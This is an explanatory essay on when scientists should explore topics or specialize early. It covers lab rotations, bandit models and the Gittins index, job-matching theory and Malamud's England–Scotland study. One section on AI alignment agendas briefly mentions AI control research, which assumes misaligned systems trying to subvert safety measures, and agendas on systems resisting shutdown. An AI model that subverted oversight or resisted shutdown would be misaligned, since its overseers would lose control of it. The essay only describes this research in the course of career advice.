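# Exploration and Early Specialization in Scientific Careers

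## What does a scientist choose between when exploring or specializing?

Early specialization in science means committing to one research topic before trying alternatives. Exploration means spending time on unfamiliar topics, partly to learn how good those topics are and how well one does at them. For example, a new doctoral student in biology can join a laboratory and start her thesis now, or spend her first year trying three laboratories and then pick one.

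Some doctoral students try several laboratories before choosing one, while others join a laboratory at the start. *Rotations*, a guide for biomedical students at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), describes a first year with one quarter in each of three laboratories, after which the student selects one for the thesis. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Direct Admit Students* describes how a student can skip the fall rotations if a faculty member sponsors her from the start and agrees to support her for the whole doctorate. If she later has to change laboratories, the sponsor pays for one month's trial in another. Emory University, which calls the two routes "join now" and "join later," gives its chemistry students about three and a half weeks in each of three laboratories, so trying all three takes some ten weeks there, compared with most of an academic year at UCSF.

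A student who rotates through laboratories gives up a head start. According to Georgetown University's *Research Rotations*, the pharmacology program does not expect rotating students to complete projects, while a classmate who joined a laboratory in September may have usable data by spring. In return, the rotating student gets information that is hard to get otherwise. The career office at UCSF warns first-year students that every year some of them join laboratories that do not suit them, because it is hard to know what to look for. MIT's *What about Rotations?* argues instead that full rotations are unnecessary, since a student can learn enough from reading papers, attending lab meetings and shadowing people at work. This is one program's judgment from experience, not the result of a controlled study, but it shows that some ways of exploring take less time than others.

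### The terms of the trade-off

Exploration is usually contrasted with exploitation, which means continuing with the topic that looks best given current knowledge. The organization theorist James March did much to popularize this distinction. In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991), he argued that both are essential and that they compete for the same scarce resources. Someone who only explores ends up, in his words, with "too many undeveloped new ideas and too little distinctive competence," while someone who only exploits can get stuck with a mediocre option.

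March also gave a reason to expect people to err on the side of exploitation. Its returns come sooner and are more certain, so people learn its value quickly. As they get better at a familiar activity, it becomes more rewarding, so they practice it more and improve further. They can become so good at an inferior activity that a superior one looks unattractive when they first try it. March was writing about organizations, and his simulations model a group of people learning from a shared body of beliefs. He noted that individuals face the same problem, but the simulations can't be used to work out how many laboratories a doctoral student should try.

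What the student hopes to learn about is match quality: how well her abilities and tastes fit a topic or job, which is partly unknown until she has tried it. Labor economists use the idea to explain why people change employers, and Jovanovic (1979), in *Job Matching and the Theory of Turnover*, is the usual starting point. Malamud (2010), in *Breadth vs. Depth*, applied it to fields of study. In his model every course a student takes does two things at once. It adds a unit of skill in that field, and it gives a noisy signal of match quality:

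signal = true match quality + noise

The noise stands for accidents such as a poor teacher or a bad term. Since accidents tend to cancel out, several courses are more informative than one. With the values in Malamud's simulations, a student who has taken *n* courses in a field should give her experience there a weight of *n*/(*n* + 4) and her prior belief the rest. The weight on experience is a third after two courses and 60% after six.

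Skills matter to the choice because some lose most of their value when a scientist changes topic. These are called specific skills, while transferable skills keep their value. The distinction comes from the economist Gary Becker's 1964 work, which, as *The Theory of Human Capital Revisited* (2002) recounts, separated training useful to any employer from training useful only to the firm providing it. For a scientist, the topic takes the place of the firm. Knowing how to keep a particular species of worm alive is specific and knowing statistics is mostly transferable, but a lot of expertise falls somewhere between the two.

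A switching cost is the output, time or standing that a person loses by moving from one topic to another. Malamud's simulations give a way to count the lost skill. Suppose a degree consists of 21 courses and there are two fields. A student who specializes early takes two courses in each field and then 17 more in the one she prefers, so she ends with 19 courses' worth of skill in her chosen field and two in the other. A student who specializes late takes six in each and then nine more, and ends with 15 and six. The early specializer has four more courses' worth of skill in her field, but she chose it with less information. If she chose wrongly and switches, she loses 17 courses' worth of skill, while the late specializer would lose nine. In the model, a person switches only when the other field looks better by enough to make up for that loss.

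Counting courses overstates the skill a scientist loses by changing fields, because it treats all skill as specific to one field. A chemist who moves into biology still knows how to design an experiment. But the count also leaves out the loss of standing, since a scientist who changes topic leaves behind colleagues who know her work and editors who trust her.

The last factor is the horizon, the time left to use what has been learned. Becker's chapter *Investment in Human Capital* explains that training can be worthwhile even if it lowers receipts now, provided it raises later receipts enough. Exploration works the same way. A student who spends a year finding a better topic may have decades to use it, while a researcher who does the same in the middle of a two-year fellowship may have only months before she must show results. The horizon can also be much shorter than a career if the grant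 runs out or the field moves on and the knowledge becomes outdated.

### Three decisions under one name

People use "specialize" for at least three different decisions, and advice about careers tends to slide from one to another.

- When to specialize in education. English universities have traditionally admitted students to a named subject, while Scottish students have taken several subjects for two years before settling, a contrast that Malamud exploits.
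- How far to move between projects. This comes up again each time a scientist finishes a piece of work. A pivot is a move away from one's earlier research or training, and each study measures its size in its own way. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026), which follows people into doctoral programs, uses three measures side by side: a yes-or-no indicator, a "behavioral" distance and an "intellectual" distance.
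- How broad to be over a whole career. Studies that compare generalists with specialists usually mean this: scientists whose published work spans many fields, or few.

How early a scientist specializes and how far she moves between topics do not determine how broad her career will be. A student who tries three laboratories and then studies a single enzyme for forty years has specialized late, made only short moves and had a narrow career. A mathematician who commits to number theory at eighteen may move by modest steps into cryptography and then into the security of elections, which gives her a broad career even though she specialized early and never made a large pivot.

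Evidence on one of these decisions does not settle the others, partly because the stakes differ. A nineteen-year-old who changes subject loses some coursework, whereas a forty-five-year-old professor who changes topic loses two decades of specific skill and has fewer years to rebuild it. The evidence also rests on different comparisons. A university system can impose the timing of specialization on all its students regardless of preference, while scientists mostly choose their own pivots, for reasons that may themselves affect how the work turns out. Even if two broad years at a Scottish university helped students, it would not follow that a professor should change topic. Similarly, a pivot penalty (lower average impact for work further from its author's earlier work) would not show that students should narrow sooner.

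### What studies count as success

Whether exploration benefits a scientist depends on how researchers measure success, and no available measure comes close to what most people mean by a good scientific career.

Paper counts are the simplest measure of a scientist's output. They don't measure whether a paper matters, and they depend on the customs of the field and the size of the team. They may also be becoming less reliable. *Risky Business*, an article from the Foundational Questions Institute (FQxI), describes how James Evans and colleagues analyzed 41 million papers, using a language model to flag those written wholly or partly by AI. Scientists with flagged papers published more than three times as many articles as those without. Some of the gap may exist because prolific scientists adopt new tools sooner. Either way, a count from 2026 is hard to compare with one from 2016.

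Citation percentiles are a closer measure of influence. The analyst ranks each paper against others from the same field and year, so a paper at the 90th percentile has more citations than 90% of its peers. This removes the advantage of old papers and of fields with long reference lists. Percentiles still do not measure quality, and they are especially hard to interpret when a scientist changes topics. When a chemist moves into neuroscience, her papers are ranked against neuroscience papers, but the readers who know her name are still in chemistry. Her percentile may drop because her work is worse or because neuroscientists have not heard of her yet, and an analyst cannot tell which from the percentile alone.

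Hit papers are those among the 5% most cited in their field and year, unless a study sets another cut-off. Researchers study them because averages can hide the results that matter most. Exploring might lower the typical paper's impact and still raise the chance of an exceptional one. But hits are rare. If each of a young scientist's ten papers had an independent 5% chance of being a hit, she would have about a 60% chance of having none, so the measure is close to useless for judging one person early on and works only across large groups. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* uses a lower cut-off for doctoral students, recording whether each is in the top 20% of their own program's entering cohort by publications or by citations. Because this measure ranks people, results based on it are not interchangeable with results about hit papers.

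Studies also commonly measure whether people stay in research or finish the doctorate. They often infer staying from whether a person's name keeps appearing on papers, so a researcher who moves to a company and stops publishing looks the same as one who gave up. Leaving can also be a good result. Exploration has served its purpose if a student finds out in her second year that she dislikes research and leaves for something she is good at.

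Earnings are useful for following graduates into many occupations because pay, unlike papers, is comparable across them. But they are a poor measure of scientific contribution, and they miss part of what makes a good match. Malamud concedes in a footnote that match quality could include anything about a field that affects a person's well-being, while his data contain only wages and crude measures of satisfaction.

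Comparing scientists who explore with those who specialize is also difficult because the two groups may have differed before they took either path (selection bias). Sampling only scientists who stayed in science makes this worse (survivorship bias). Two research designs address part of the problem.

A within-person comparison, which statisticians make with "individual fixed effects," compares a scientist's papers with others by the same scientist. This controls for talent and anything else about the person that stays constant, but not for things that change over time, such as a scientist's decision to switch topics just when her old one has run out of promising questions.

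A difference-in-differences design estimates the effect of an event by taking the change in a group it affected and subtracting the change over the same period in a similar group it did not affect. If output fell by three papers in the affected group and by one in the other, the estimated effect is a loss of two papers. This assumes that output would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the event.

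### Committing to an agenda in AI alignment

AI alignment research looks for ways to make AI systems act as people intend, including systems whose work people can no longer check easily. It is part of technical AI safety, which aims to keep future AI systems from doing large unintended harm through technical work. Its topics vary widely. *Technical AI Safety Research Taxonomy Attempt 2025* (2025), by a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, lists, among others, value learning (teaching models objectives that fit human aims) and scalable oversight (keeping systems aligned when nobody can practically evaluate their outputs directly).

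People in the field usually organize their work by research agenda, a linked set of questions, methods and assumptions that a group pursues over several projects. Arb Research uses agendas as the unit of its annual review of technical AI safety for 2025, but acknowledges that the boundaries between them are messy. The work in an agenda may share methods, aims, or just the same leaders and collaborators. Some agendas are tightly coherent, like the AI company Anthropic's work on "circuits," the interacting parts inside a neural network. Others have no leader, and the largest, nudging models toward better behavior by training on their outputs, occupies more than 500 full-time workers by the review's rough estimate.

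*Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), an entry on the website of the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, gives a fair idea of the agenda a newcomer would be joining. Researchers study the internals of AI models with light tools, such as probes that detect a concept in a model's internal activity, and apply these tools to concrete safety problems. They leave aside the more ambitious goal of reverse-engineering the whole model. The entry's "theory of change" is that skill with these tools should quickly yield ways to monitor and control models, for instance by detecting hidden goals, and so make AI safer.

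A newcomer who commits to an agenda spends their first year or more on one research program, learning its tools, working with its people and building a reputation among its readers. Skills in programming and experimental design would transfer to most other empirical agendas, but close familiarity with one family of probes might not. That familiarity would be of little use in agent foundations, which uses mathematics and philosophy to study concepts such as agency and optimization.

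A scientist who chooses a research agenda also takes on its premises. In Arb Research's summary, the training-based agenda assumes, among other things, that AI progress is generally smooth and that models will find it hard to deceive people without practice. AI control researchers suppose that early powerful systems are misaligned and actively trying to subvert safety measures, and study how to get useful work out of them anyway. They need not believe this will happen, only that it is worth planning for. Still, a scientist who moves between these two agendas changes both her methods and the situation she is preparing for. Agendas also differ in the problem they address. *Orthodox Problems* (2025), in the same Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, connects 24 agendas to the difficulty of specifying human values and six to the tendency of a goal-directed system to resist shutdown or modification.

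The agendas also change. The 2025 edition of the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety split some, merged others, and moved inactive ones to a list called the "Graveyard." Its editors expect to have to change the categories again in coming years.

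## What do models of search and job matching recommend early in a career?

Mathematicians study the choice between exploration and exploitation as the bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit," an old term for a slot machine. A gambler faces several machines whose payout rates she does not know and must choose which to play next. Each play brings in some money and a little information about that machine. For a scientist, the machines are topics and a play is a period of work on one.

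### A worked example

Suppose a student has a known topic that yields 1 unit a year of whatever she wants from research. A new topic would yield 2 units a year with probability 0.3 and only 0.2 with probability 0.7, and she can find out which only by working on it for *t* years. If it yields only 0.2, she goes back to the known topic and loses *c* units by switching. She has *T* years in total, including the trial. The numbers are invented to illustrate the trade-off.

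On average the new topic yields 0.74 a year (0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 0.2), which is less than the known topic. If the student had to pick one topic now and keep it forever, she should stay where she is. But she can leave after the trial, and this changes the answer. If she tries the new topic, she can expect 0.74*t* during the trial. For the remaining *T* − *t* years she has a 30% chance of getting 2 a year and a 70% chance of getting 1 a year minus the cost of going back:

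0.74*t* + 0.3 × 2(*T* − *t*) + 0.7 × [(*T* − *t*) − *c*] = 1.3*T* − 0.56*t* − 0.7*c*

Staying with the known topic would give her *T*, so

gain from trying = 0.3*T* − 0.56*t* − 0.7*c*

The first term is a 30% chance of gaining one extra unit a year for the whole period. The second is a 70% chance of losing 0.8 units a year for as long as the trial lasts, and the third is a 70% chance of incurring the switching cost.

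With a one-year trial, the student breaks even at a horizon of about 1.9 years if she loses no output by switching. If she loses a full year's output by going back, she needs a horizon of 4.2 years.

| Horizon | Gain if going back is free | Gain if going back costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.34 | −0.36 |
| 5 years | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| 10 years | 2.44 | 1.74 |
| 30 years | 8.44 | 7.74 |

The basic case for exploring early is that a trial requires about the same sacrifice whenever it happens, while its benefit grows with the time left to enjoy it. What a person gives up by switching hardly matters with thirty years left, but it determines whether the move is worthwhile when only three remain.

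Most students who follow this advice and try a second topic will end up slightly worse off. When going back is free, seven in ten lose 0.8 of a unit on the trial and return to their first topic. The average gain comes entirely from the other three in ten, who each get 30 extra units over a thirty-year horizon. So a survey of people who had tried a second topic could find that most thought it a waste of time, even if trying it was the right decision for all of them.

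The break-even horizon also depends on the chance of a good outcome. If that chance were 10% instead of 30%, the horizon for a one-year trial would rise from 1.9 to 7.2 years with no switching cost, and from 4.2 to 16.2 years with a switching cost of 1. Shorter trials break even much sooner. If a three-month rotation were enough to reveal the outcome, it would break even within six months, given the original 30% chance and no switching cost.

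The formula assumes that the student leaves a bad topic once she has identified it. Leaving gains her 0.8 a year, so if she loses 1 by going back and has less than fifteen months left, she does better by staying in the bad topic.

### The Gittins index

With one known topic and one unknown, the two plans are easy to compare. With five or ten uncertain topics, a full plan has to specify what to do after every possible sequence of results, and the number of possible plans becomes enormous. In 1974 Gittins and Jones proved that, under certain conditions, one can avoid comparing all these plans by giving each topic its own score and always working on the topic with the highest score. Banks and Sundaram (1994), in *Switching Costs and the Gittins Index*, consider this perhaps the most powerful result in the literature on bandits.

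The score, now called the Gittins index, is

index = the highest value, over all stopping rules, of (expected discounted yield until stopping) ÷ (expected discounted time until stopping)

A stopping rule is a plan for when to quit, such as "leave after a year if it is going badly." Discounting makes a unit count for less the later it arrives. Next year's unit counts for β, the following year's for β², and so on, where β is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The index is therefore the best average yield per year that someone could get from a topic if she could quit whenever she liked.

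Banks and Sundaram use an equivalent definition. Their index is the smallest lump sum for which the student would immediately give up the topic for good. Multiplying it by 1 − β gives the yearly figure.

In the worked example, with a one-year trial and free return, the best stopping rule for the new topic is to quit after a year if it yields 0.2 and otherwise stay forever. Hence

index = [0.74 + 0.3 × 2β/(1 − β)] ÷ [1 + 0.3β/(1 − β)]

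At a discount factor of 0.9, the new topic's index is 6.14 ÷ 3.7, or about 1.66. At 0.5, it is 1.34 ÷ 1.3, or about 1.03. The known topic yields 1 every year, so its index is 1 in both cases. The student should therefore try the new topic at either discount factor, though at 0.5 the two options are nearly equal, and below about 0.46 she should stay with the known topic. At 0.9, she should try the new topic even if the known one yielded a guaranteed 1.5 a year, twice the new topic's average yield.

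One can read the discount factor as the chance that the work continues for another year. A factor of 0.9 then corresponds to an expected ten years of work, and a factor of 0.5 to two years, so the index captures the same effect of the horizon as the simpler formula.

The index is most useful when there are many topics. Suppose the student has three unrelated, untried topics like this one. At a discount factor of 0.9, each has an index of 1.66, so she should try them one after another until one turns out well, and return to the known topic only if all three fail. She has a 66% chance of finding at least one good topic. If a fourth turned up, she would only have to calculate its index and compare it with the others, which would stay the same.

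The proof relies on several conditions:

- The topics are independent, so working on one reveals nothing about the others, and a topic does not change while nobody is working on it.
- Discounting is geometric, meaning that each further year of delay reduces the value of a unit by the same proportion.
- The horizon is endless, with no fixed date at which everything stops.
- Moving between topics costs nothing.

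No scientific career meets all of these.

### Deadlines and switching costs

A fixed end date is a problem because it makes the value of information depend on how much time is left. Banks and Sundaram cite a proof by Berry and Fristedt (1985) that the theorem requires geometric discounting. A three-year fellowship doesn't meet this requirement, because each year counts in full until the last day and nothing counts afterwards. In the worked example with free return, the new topic is worth trying with three years left but not with one, although the student has learned nothing about it in between. She has to plan backward from the deadline instead of comparing fixed scores.

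With switching costs, a single score per topic cannot be enough, because if two topics are otherwise identical, the one the student is already working on is better. Banks and Sundaram therefore allowed each topic two scores, one for when it is in use and one for when it is idle. They proved that no such scoring system gives the best choice in every case, even when every switch has the same fixed cost.

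Their counterexample has two uncertain topics. Topic A, which the student is working on, has a 3 in 17 chance of being productive, and topic B has a 27 in 50 chance. A productive topic yields 1 every period, and an unproductive one yields nothing. One period of work on a topic reveals which kind it is. The discount factor is 0.5, and each move between topics subtracts 0.5 from that period's payoff. The best plan is to work on A for one more period and move to B only if A fails. This plan is worth about 0.592, compared with 0.58 for moving to B at once. But any scoring rule that compares either topic correctly with one that has a known, constant payoff must score A at 0.300 and B at 0.302, so a student who followed the scores would move too soon.

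A score based only on B can't capture the value of moving there, because that value depends on what the student is leaving and whether she would go back to it if B failed. She would return to a sure thing and incur the moving cost a second time, but she would not return to A, whose prospects are too poor to justify that cost.

An optimal index does exist in Weitzman's "Pandora's box" problem (1979), which Banks and Sundaram mention for contrast. In that problem, a person pays to open each option the first time and can return to it later for free. This would fit a scientist who has to learn the basics of a field once and never forgets them. It fits less well if she also has to catch up on the literature and rebuild her contacts each time she returns.

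Later work has produced usable approximations. Asawa and Teneketzis (1996) gave each option a "continuation index," which is its ordinary Gittins index, and a "switching index." *A Faster Index Algorithm and a Computational Study for Bandits* presents a quicker way to calculate both, but notes that they only partly characterize the best policy and that the full problem is intractable. In *Computing an Index Policy for Bandits with Switching Penalties*, Niño-Mora extends the method to switches that take time as well as money, which is closer to the months a scientist spends retraining.

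For a young scientist, the size of the switching cost matters more than the missing theorem. In the worked example with a discount factor of 0.5, a switching cost of 0.11 for going back, or about six weeks' output, is enough to make the trial a bad idea. With a discount factor of 0.9, the switching cost would have to be nearly four years' output. Someone with a long horizon can therefore misjudge switching costs by a lot and still be right to explore.

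### Learning about a job by doing it

Labor economists reached similar conclusions with their models of match quality. In Jovanovic's model, a worker and her employer learn how good the match is from her output, and their estimate becomes more precise the longer she stays. If the results are bad enough, she leaves and tries another job.

Two consequences carry over to research topics. First, a person should tolerate a somewhat disappointing start, because a new job may still turn out to be very good, while one she has held for ten years probably won't surprise her. The student in the worked example does this when she accepts an expected 0.74 during the trial year instead of 1. Second, most people who have stayed in a job for a long time are suited to it, so they would be more productive than newcomers even if nobody's skills improved. The success of a professor who has spent twenty years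 on one topic is therefore weak evidence that a student would do well to commit to it.

Jovanovic's model explains when a worker should leave a job, but not which kind of job to try first. Robert Miller addressed that question in *Job Matching and Occupational Choice* (1984) by treating the labor market as a bandit problem. According to the summary of his result in *Incentives to Discover Talent* (Brünner, Friebel and colleagues, 2019), a worker choosing among otherwise equal jobs takes the one with the highest information value. Young people should therefore try riskier occupations first, since they can leave if an occupation goes badly and stay for decades if it goes well.

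The worked example shows why the spread of outcomes matters. The new topic yields either 2 or 0.2, with an average of 0.74. A topic that yields 0.94 or 0.54 with equal probability has the same average, but it is never worth trying because even 0.94 is less than the known topic yields.

"Risky" here means that the quality of the match is uncertain and that a trial can resolve the uncertainty. A topic in which results depend on luck every year, however long someone has worked on it, is also risky in the everyday sense, but trying it early teaches a scientist little. The argument also requires that she can move to a safer area after a failed year in a speculative one. If she can't, the switching cost is very high and the case for starting with the riskier option may disappear.

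*The Complexity of Job Mobility Among Young Men* (Neal, 1998) adds a second thing to search for. In its model, a worker needs a good match with both a line of work and an employer. He can change employers within the same line of work, but he can't try a different line of work without leaving his employer. The best policy is to settle on a line of work first and then look for the right employer, because a good match with an employer is worth little to someone who is about to leave the occupation.

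Neal tested this on about 3,000 cases from the work histories of young men in the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, a long-running American survey. Among men who were changing jobs, those who had already changed employers within their current line of work were much less likely to leave that line of work, even when compared with men who had similar amounts of experience in it. Among men who had not yet made such a move, experience had little to do with whether they changed careers. This is good evidence against the simplest alternative, that people become less mobile as they gain experience. It doesn't prove that the men were following the best possible policy, since a man who already likes his occupation will tend to look for his next employer within it whatever his reasoning.

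Young men in general do a lot of this searching. *Job Mobility and the Careers of Young Men*, which tracked American workers at three-month intervals for up to fifteen years, found that a typical worker has seven employers in his first ten years, about two-thirds of the jobs he will ever hold.

By analogy, a student should settle on a topic before she looks for the ideal laboratory. The analogy is imperfect. A laboratory rotation tests a topic and a supervisor at the same time, so a student who hated her three months may not know whether the topic or the supervisor was the problem. And unlike the workers in Neal's model, an established professor can often change topics without changing employers.

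### When a second trial should be in a new field

Brünner and colleagues ask how someone should use time she has already set aside for learning. In their model, a person samples her talents for two periods and works in the third. After sampling field A and seeing the result, she must decide whether to sample A again or try field B. (In Malamud's model of education, by contrast, students fix the plan in advance.) Her talents in the two fields are unrelated, and each follows the same normal distribution. Each sample gives a noisy signal of the true talent.

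They prove that she should always try B, however well or badly A went. Let *V* be the variance of talent and *N* the variance of the noise. In estimating her talent in a field, she should give the first signal from that field a weight of *V*/(*V* + *N*) and the second a weight of only *V*/(2*V* + *N*). If the two variances are equal, the weights are a half and a third. A first signal from B is therefore more informative than a second signal from A, and she loses nothing by trying B, because she can go back to A if B goes badly.

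For example, suppose both variances are 1 and the first signal from A was 1. She then expects an output of 0.5 in A and 0 in B, so without further sampling she would work in A. A second sample from A raises her expected output to about 0.52, since it helps only if it is bad enough to make her switch to B. A sample from B instead raises it to about 0.60.

The advantage of trying B is greatest when the result from A was middling. A very good result makes her almost certain to choose A, and a very bad one makes her almost certain to choose B, so a sample from B is unlikely to change her decision in either case. The advantage also increases with the variance of talent, because she has more to learn.

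Specializing can be the better choice when the assumptions change, and Brünner and colleagues identify three such cases:

- Talent varies much more in one field than in the other. It can then be worth sampling that field twice, because there is more to learn about it.
- Talent follows a distribution with more extreme values than the normal one. A very good or very bad first result then leaves a lot of uncertainty about the same field, so a second look at it is valuable.
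- Sampling also builds skill that is specific to the field. Someone with a high first result may then do better to continue.

The last case is probably the most relevant to scientists, who learn their trade while they find out whether they are good at it. It suggests staying after a strong start and exploring alternatives after a mediocre one.

Nobody produces anything during the model's sampling periods, so sampling B sacrifices no more output than sampling A again. The result applies to a student who is already in a rotation year and is deciding whether to spend her second rotation in the same area. It doesn't show whether she should set aside a year for rotations in the first place, which is the question in the worked example.

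Whether a person wants to explore also depends on how much of the benefit she keeps. In the model, her pay is a weighted average of what she could produce in her better field and in her worse one, with her bargaining power, μ, as the weight on the better field. Her gain from experimenting is (2μ − 1) times the gain in output. If μ is 1, because many employers compete for her, she keeps the whole gain. At 0.75 she keeps half of it, and at 0.5 she is indifferent. Below 0.5 she is better off specializing, even though experimenting would raise output. If there is only one employer in each field, her pay in one field depends on what she could earn in the other, so finding out that she is bad at something weakens her position. Brünner and colleagues (2022) keep this result in the published version and find that experimenting is efficient for a range of talent distributions.

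The bargaining result does not hold in every model. Brünner and colleagues note that Felli and Harris (1996), in a model with two firms competing for one worker, found that the worker experiments efficiently even though her pay equals only what she is worth to the other firm. Still, a student who specializes early may be right about her own interests and yet make a choice that wastes talent, particularly if she depends on one supervisor for both money and references.

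### Learning in the careers of doctoral scientists

Few of these models have been applied to data on scientists. Natalia Mishagina's *Career Dynamics of Doctoral Scientists and Engineers* (2008) is an exception. It estimates a learning model on the careers of people with doctorates. In the model, they choose between kinds of work, their performance affects their later options, and they and their employers together learn about one of their abilities. Mishagina built the model to explain why most of them work in research and development (R&D) early in their careers, even though they would earn more in other work, and why many later leave.

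A natural explanation is that people accept low pay for a few years to learn whether they are good at research. This can make sense if research ability is hard to judge without doing the work. Those who are good at it can stay, and the others can move to work that pays better. Research corresponds to the uncertain option in the worked example.

*Empirical Analysis of Career Transitions of Sciences and Engineering Doctorates* (Mishagina, 2007) followed about 15,000 white men with doctorates in natural science or engineering between 1973 and 2001, using a survey that the US National Science Foundation ran every two years. About 72% of them started in R&D, and only half of those were still in R&D thirty years later. Of those who left, 80% went to jobs that apply scientific knowledge, such as teaching or technical consulting, and 20% left science and engineering. Moves were especially common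 in the first sixteen years in a job.

Sixteen years is a long time to find out whether one is good at research, and other findings in the paper suggest that this learning explains only some of the moves. People who moved from R&D to applied work were more likely to be tenured academics, who had presumably had time to discover their abilities. People also moved less when R&D spending was high relative to the size of the economy, so some may have left because funding ran out. Mishagina tracked moves between kinds of work, so a chemist who switched to neuroscience and stayed in research would not count as having moved.

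Some evidence also counts against the assumption that people can easily go back to work they have left. Mishagina found that whether scientists returned from applied work to R&D depended on whether they had kept publishing and patenting. She also describes a study by Biddle and Roberts of engineers who moved into management. Their model predicted that the most productive engineers would move and that those who proved to be poor managers would return to engineering. The data supported only the first prediction. If scientists who leave research find it equally hard to return, trying other work is riskier than it is in a model that lets people return freely.

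### Skill, related topics and change

The simplest versions of these models treat a person's skill as fixed, but a student who stays with her known topic gets better at it, so a year away also delays that improvement. If each year of practice in a topic adds 0.1 to her yearly output there, including in the new topic if it turns out well, then a one-year trial with free return gains 0.07 less for every year of the horizon after the first. At ten years the gain drops from 2.44 to 1.81, and the break-even horizon rises from 1.9 years to 2.1. Exploring remains worthwhile at long horizons unless practice adds more than 0.43 a year, nearly half of her initial output. Skill that fades when she leaves a topic would also count against exploring, and it would break the theorem's condition that idle topics do not change.

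A student can also learn about one topic by trying another. If she discovers that she hates working with animals, she has learned something about every topic that involves them. This can make exploration more valuable, because one trial may settle several questions, but it also makes similar trials redundant. If three unrelated topics each have a 30% chance of being good, a student who tries all three has a 66% chance of finding a good one. If the three always succeed or fail together, she has only a 30% chance, and after one failure there is no point in trying the others. She should therefore choose trials that differ in the respects she is unsure about. The Gittins index cannot account for this, because it scores each topic without regard to the others.

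Finally, the value of a topic changes over time. A promising area may get crowded, or a new instrument may make an unproductive one worth studying. Suppose the good topic in the worked example keeps its advantage for only three years after the trial and then yields no more than the known one. With a one-year trial and free return, the gain at a thirty-year horizon falls from 8.44 to 0.64. The length of the student's career then hardly affects the gain, which depends mainly on how long the good topic keeps its advantage. Change can also be a reason to explore again later, since a topic she rightly rejected at 25 may be the best one available at 40.

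## Does specializing later in education lead to better matches?

In Britain, students who specialize later more often find work related to their degrees, but they do not appear to earn more. The evidence comes from Ofer Malamud's comparison of England and Scotland, which largely share a labor market but have long had students specialize at different times. English students apply to study one subject at the start of their last year of school, while Scottish students make their final choice at the end of their second year at university, when they are nearly two years older than English students are when they apply.

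### Switching as a test of match quality

*Discovering One's Talent* (Malamud, 2009) compares how often English and Scottish graduates take jobs unrelated to their degrees. English students specialize earlier, so they have more field-specific skill to lose by switching. If a degree is valuable mainly for the specific skills it provides, Scottish graduates should therefore switch more often. But English students also choose their field with less information, so more of them discover during the degree that another field would have suited them better. If match quality matters enough, English graduates should switch more often despite the larger loss.

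He tested this mainly with university records on people who graduated in 1980 and went straight into work, 10,455 from English universities and 3,427 from Scottish ones. He sorted degrees and jobs into 12 broad fields and counted graduates as switchers if their job was in a different field from their degree, as when a physics graduate became a programmer. By this measure, 49% of the English graduates and 42% of the Scottish ones switched. He also used a smaller survey of 1,242 English and 213 Scottish graduates that recorded their jobs six years after graduation.

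The table gives the Scottish switching rate minus the English one, in percentage points. Every figure controls for sex, age, marital status, school grades and parents' occupations.

| Comparison | Background controls only | Also field of study | Also region of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| University records | −8 | −6 | −5 |
| University records, using home country | −11 | −9 | −10 |
| Same, with only northern England | −9* | −10 | −13 |
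| Survey, first year | −15 | −9 | +1* |
| Survey, sixth year | −17 | −11 | −5* |

\* Not statistically significant at the 5% level.

The second and third rows deal with students who crossed the border to study. About 7% of Scottish students and 3% of English students did so, and they may have been unusual. An undecided English student, for example, might have picked Scotland for its flexibility. Malamud used each student's home country to predict where they would study, and based the comparison on that prediction. The gap grew, as expected if undecided students had been moving to Scotland.

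The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Malamud's preferred estimate in the text is about 6 points, but the corresponding figures in his table are 9 to 11, and most of his robustness checks give about 5. In one check, he drops education graduates, who make up just over 1% of the sample, and the gap falls from 8.9 points to 5.2. Dropping so few people can't plausibly change the gap that much, so the figures probably come from different versions of the analysis.

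The gap varies by field in a way that fits his explanation. It is 21 points in the arts and 14 in mathematics and computing, but close to zero in health, where medical degrees are equally specialized in both countries. Among engineers who moved from one branch to another, such as from mechanical to electrical, it is only 3 to 6 points.

As a further check, Malamud compared England with Wales, where students specialize just as early, and found no significant difference. He also found none between people with English and Scottish graduate degrees, which require an early choice in both countries. The second check is weak because its margin of error is about eight points either way, so it could have missed a gap of six points.

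### Other differences between the two countries

Differences in who goes to university are unlikely to explain the result. In two national samples of people born in 1958 and 1970, the same share in both countries had a university degree by age 26 (8% in the first sample and 12% in the second). Scottish degrees usually take four years instead of three, but many Scots start university after one year less of school.

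Malamud also argues that Scots are not simply less inclined to change direction, since 18% of them changed subject at university, compared with 7% of English students. This is weak evidence, because most English universities make students who change subject start again.

A more serious complication is that Scottish pupils needed exams in five or six subjects to enter university, while English pupils needed two or three. The comparison therefore measures the effect of a broader education from the mid-teens onward, and two years of broad study at university alone might have a smaller effect.

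Employers in Scotland may also prefer graduates with related degrees, since the first-year gap in the survey disappears once Malamud controls for region of work. He warns that this control can mislead because graduates choose where to work. The survey also included few Scots, and 71% of them worked in Scotland, compared with 2% of the English graduates, so the effect of the degree is hard to separate from that of the place. In the much larger university records, the gap remains after controlling for region.

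Some graduates switch fields for reasons unrelated to learning about fit. Government funding limited the number of places in each subject in England, so some students probably studied a subject they hadn't wanted and left it when they could. Among students with top school grades, who could choose freely, the gap is 3.8 points. Switching also rose during the recessions of the early 1980s and early 1990s, when graduates took what work they could find. But a shortage of jobs in some fields can't fully explain the switching, because graduates moved in both directions between the same pairs of fields.

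Another problem is that Malamud models match quality as fixed. If interests change as people get older, a student who chooses nearly two years later will pick something closer to what she wants at graduation, even if she learned nothing from trying other subjects. The comparison therefore cannot separate the benefit of exploring from the benefit of waiting. Students may also choose partly by accident. *Timing Is Everything* (Patterson, Pope and Feudo, 2019) suggests that small changes in when students encounter a subject may affect whether they major in it.

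### Did late specializers overtake early ones in pay?

Popular retellings, including one by the writer David Epstein, have made Malamud's work widely known. Neither paper shows that late specializers earn less than early specializers at first and later overtake them, although some retellings claim this.

*Discovering One's Talent* doesn't estimate graduates' pay, but in *Breadth vs. Depth*, Malamud used the survey to compare earnings one year and six years after graduation. With controls for background, field, industry and region, Scottish graduates earned about 3% less than English graduates in the first year and about 1% less in the sixth. Neither difference is statistically significant. The margin of error in the sixth year is about 10% either way, so either group could still have a moderate advantage.

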